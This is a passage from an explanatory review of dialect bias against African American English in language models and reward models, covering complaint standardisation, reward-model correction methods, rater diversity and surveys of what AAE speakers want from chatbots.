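| GPT-4o-mini, education | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o-mini, socioeconomic status | 0.024 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o-mini, age | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Jev, education | 0.008 | −0.007 |
| Jev, age | 0.015 | −0.012 |

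Rewriting reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%. For money alone, the education gap fell by about 78%, from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, and the class gap by about 48%, from 0.80 to 0.42. None of the remaining gaps was statistically distinguishable from zero. A repeat on 100 complaints, with all decisions made on the same day, was too small to confirm the benefit.

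In Jev, the same rewriting reversed two gaps, so that younger and less educated styles did better, possibly because some of the original style survived. The intended social group accounted for 72% of the variation in vocabulary between versions of a complaint before rewriting and 32% afterwards. Averaging the decisions from three standard styles (plain, formal and simple) brought all of Jev's gaps very close to zero.

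Individual decisions did not become clearly more stable. The average difference between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138, which could be chance, and Jev's hardly changed. Priest suggests that a standardising rewrite is another paraphrase, and these systems are sensitive to any paraphrase. Using three styles reduced the differences in scores by 18 to 19%, though part of that comes simply from averaging three decisions. The chance that two versions got different decisions on money fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% in GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% in Jev.

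After the complaints were rewritten, both systems remained about as sensitive as before to whether the bank was at fault. But in 6.5% of the standardised texts, at least one of the two auditing models flagged a change of fact that could affect the remedy. The rewrites also made complaints more formal and less emotional, which could hide a customer's distress. Priest therefore recommends using the rewrite only for the automated decision and keeping the customer's own words for the record and for human review.

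Standardising would be riskier with dialect. A rewrite that dropped the habitual "be" in "They be charging me a late fee" could turn a complaint about many fees into a complaint about one. Priest didn't test how often this would happen.

### Correcting the reward model

Developers can also try to correct the reward model, which would affect every language model they train with it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this by adding training examples. They looked for pairs of answers in which neither had a particular feature, such as jargon, and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer. They then trained the reward model to keep preferring the original winner.

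Training reward models against vagueness, jargon, length, lists and flattery lowered their average rate of disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The untuned models had favored lists and flattery no more than people did, so the training made them penalize these features too much. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed about the same.

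Copying this method directly for dialect would be a serious mistake, because the added examples always attach the feature to the worse answer and so teach a model to dislike the feature rather than ignore it. That may be acceptable for vagueness, but with AAE it would create the penalty the developer wanted to remove. Neutral training data would need good AAE answers to beat bad SAE answers as often as good SAE answers beat bad AAE ones, so that dialect doesn't help predict the winner. Fluent speakers would have to write the AAE, because a model trained on text converted by a rule-based program might learn to handle only that program's odd spellings.

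Fein and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal vectors separately over verbose and concise answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a "length direction". They then removed the component along that direction from each answer's vector before the model calculated the reward.

In an older model that favoured long answers, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. It also reduced biases related to expressions of uncertainty and to the order of answers, while average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It did not work for sycophancy, because attempts to make models agree less with users who were wrong also made them agree less with users who were right, or made them worse in some other way. Fein and colleagues say that one direction also can't capture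 a reward model's bias toward particular chatbots' writing styles.

They did not test dialect. The direction that represents a dropped copula might be as easy to remove as the one for length, but habitual "be" carries meaning, and removing its direction could make the model misread the sentence. Overcorrection is another risk, and is apparently why several newer reward models penalise long answers.

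### More varied raters

Hiring a few AAE speakers does little to correct a bias shared by the other raters in a large pool. Suppose that AAE speakers are indifferent and the other raters prefer the SAE version of an answer 65% of the time. If AAE speakers make up 10% of the pool, the overall preference falls to 63.5%, and the reward gap inferred from the choices falls from 0.62 to 0.55. If they make up half, the preference is 57.5% and the gap is 0.30. Even then, with β at 4, tuning would multiply the odds of an SAE answer by about 3, compared with about 12 if no raters spoke AAE.

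Developers would also have to commission AAE answers for raters to judge. They could give AAE speakers' ratings of those answers more weight, or tell all raters which dialect they are reading, as Sap and colleagues did with some annotators. No study seems to have tested whether either change affects a reward model's scores.

Developers should not assume that AAE speakers would prefer answers in AAE. A more varied pool of raters makes the ratings more representative, which is worthwhile even if they choose answers in SAE.

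### Ignoring dialect, adapting to it, or letting users choose

People also disagree about what a remedy should achieve. Training for equal scores and standardising complaints are both based on the idea that a model should ignore dialect. Some people instead want models to recognise a user's dialect and answer in it, while others would let users decide.

Ignoring dialect makes most sense when a model judges someone. A complaint or a job application deserves the same decision whichever dialect it is written in. But a model that can't recognise African American English (AAE) will misread habitual "be", so a model has to notice the dialect to understand the facts and then disregard it when judging the person. Kondapally and colleagues add that equal scores are not enough if a model still treats Black language as inferior.

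Adapting to the user's dialect makes more sense in conversation, where an answer in that dialect may be easier or more pleasant to read. But the model has to guess how a person wants to be addressed, which can amount to guessing their race from a few lines of text, and a wrong guess can be insulting. A setting that users control avoids the guess, but many people never look at settings, so the default would still decide how the model treats most of them.

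### What AAE speakers say they want

Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans about situations such as getting help with work, talking to a customer service bot, and having software complete a text message. For each, participants could choose SAE always, AAE always, automatic matching, a setting they could switch themselves, or no preference.

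More participants chose SAE or the switch than the other options. Participants tended to prefer SAE in formal situations, particularly email, and were more open to AAE in personal ones. They found automatic matching more acceptable in text messages, where the software continues the user's own writing. The sample was small and well educated, and the situations were imagined.

In a separate part of the study, 228 Black Americans judged passages without being asked what they wanted from a chatbot. Each passage began with the words of a real speaker or writer, followed by either the original ending or one written by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 or Mixtral. They rated their agreement with statements about the ending from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows average ratings for the original endings and for those by two of the models.

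| Statement about the ending | Source | Original | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains features of AAE | Interviews | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| It contains features of AAE | Tweets | −0.57 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| It sounds like mockery | Interviews | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.46 |
| It sounds like mockery | Tweets | −0.79 | −0.57 | 0.14 |
| It would offend me from a chatbot | Tweets | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.07 |

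Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models' AAE was about as authentic as people's, and on average annotators didn't find it offensive. But the models used more AAE features than the speakers they were imitating, which could mean they were exaggerating. Annotators slightly agreed that Llama's tweets sounded like mockery. When given only an instruction, the models often refused or went off topic, and they did best after seeing examples of real speech.

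People may react differently when the chatbot speaks as itself. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 AAE speakers and 487 speakers of queer slang, the vocabulary associated with LGBTQ+ communities. Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details in them. A supposed chatbot offered help in SAE after one video and in the participant's own variety after the other. Participants could use its response or work out the answer themselves. GPT-4 had written the offers in advance as stock phrases that didn't reveal the answer, so participants could judge them by little except their style.

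AAE speakers preferred the SAE chatbot, with a Cohen's d of 0.44. They also trusted it more (0.19), found it more satisfying (0.20) and less frustrating (0.21), and accepted its help slightly more often (0.12). They did not feel more connected to the AAE chatbot. Speakers of queer slang had no overall preference. They felt more connected to the chatbot that used slang but also found it more frustrating. According to the article's abstract, both groups relied more on the SAE chatbot, but the difference among queer slang speakers was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

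Some AAE speakers liked the AAE chatbot, and one wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking." Others found it unnatural or disrespectful. One objected to an AI using the dialect, especially if the programmer wasn't Black, and another wrote that the chatbot sounded as though it didn't know "how to speak proper English". Basoah and colleagues suggest that AAE speakers and queer slang speakers reacted differently partly because people often learn AAE at home as children and usually pick up queer slang later. Imitating AAE may therefore feel more like taking someone's identity.

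The remark about proper English is hard to interpret. Bourdieu would have taken it to mean that speakers of a less valued variety accept how the market values it. But a preference for SAE can also be a practical choice by people who have seen others penalised for AAE, or simply an opinion about how machines should talk. Developers have no good reason to overrule the preference in any of these cases. The experiment also used only brief exchanges, questions in SAE and a few stock phrases, so it can't show how people would feel about a fluent AAE chatbot they had chosen themselves.

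Both studies support SAE as a default for most tasks, and Sandoval and colleagues' survey supports letting users change it. But a preference about how a chatbot should talk doesn't justify a chatbot that understands AAE less well or judges its writers more harshly.
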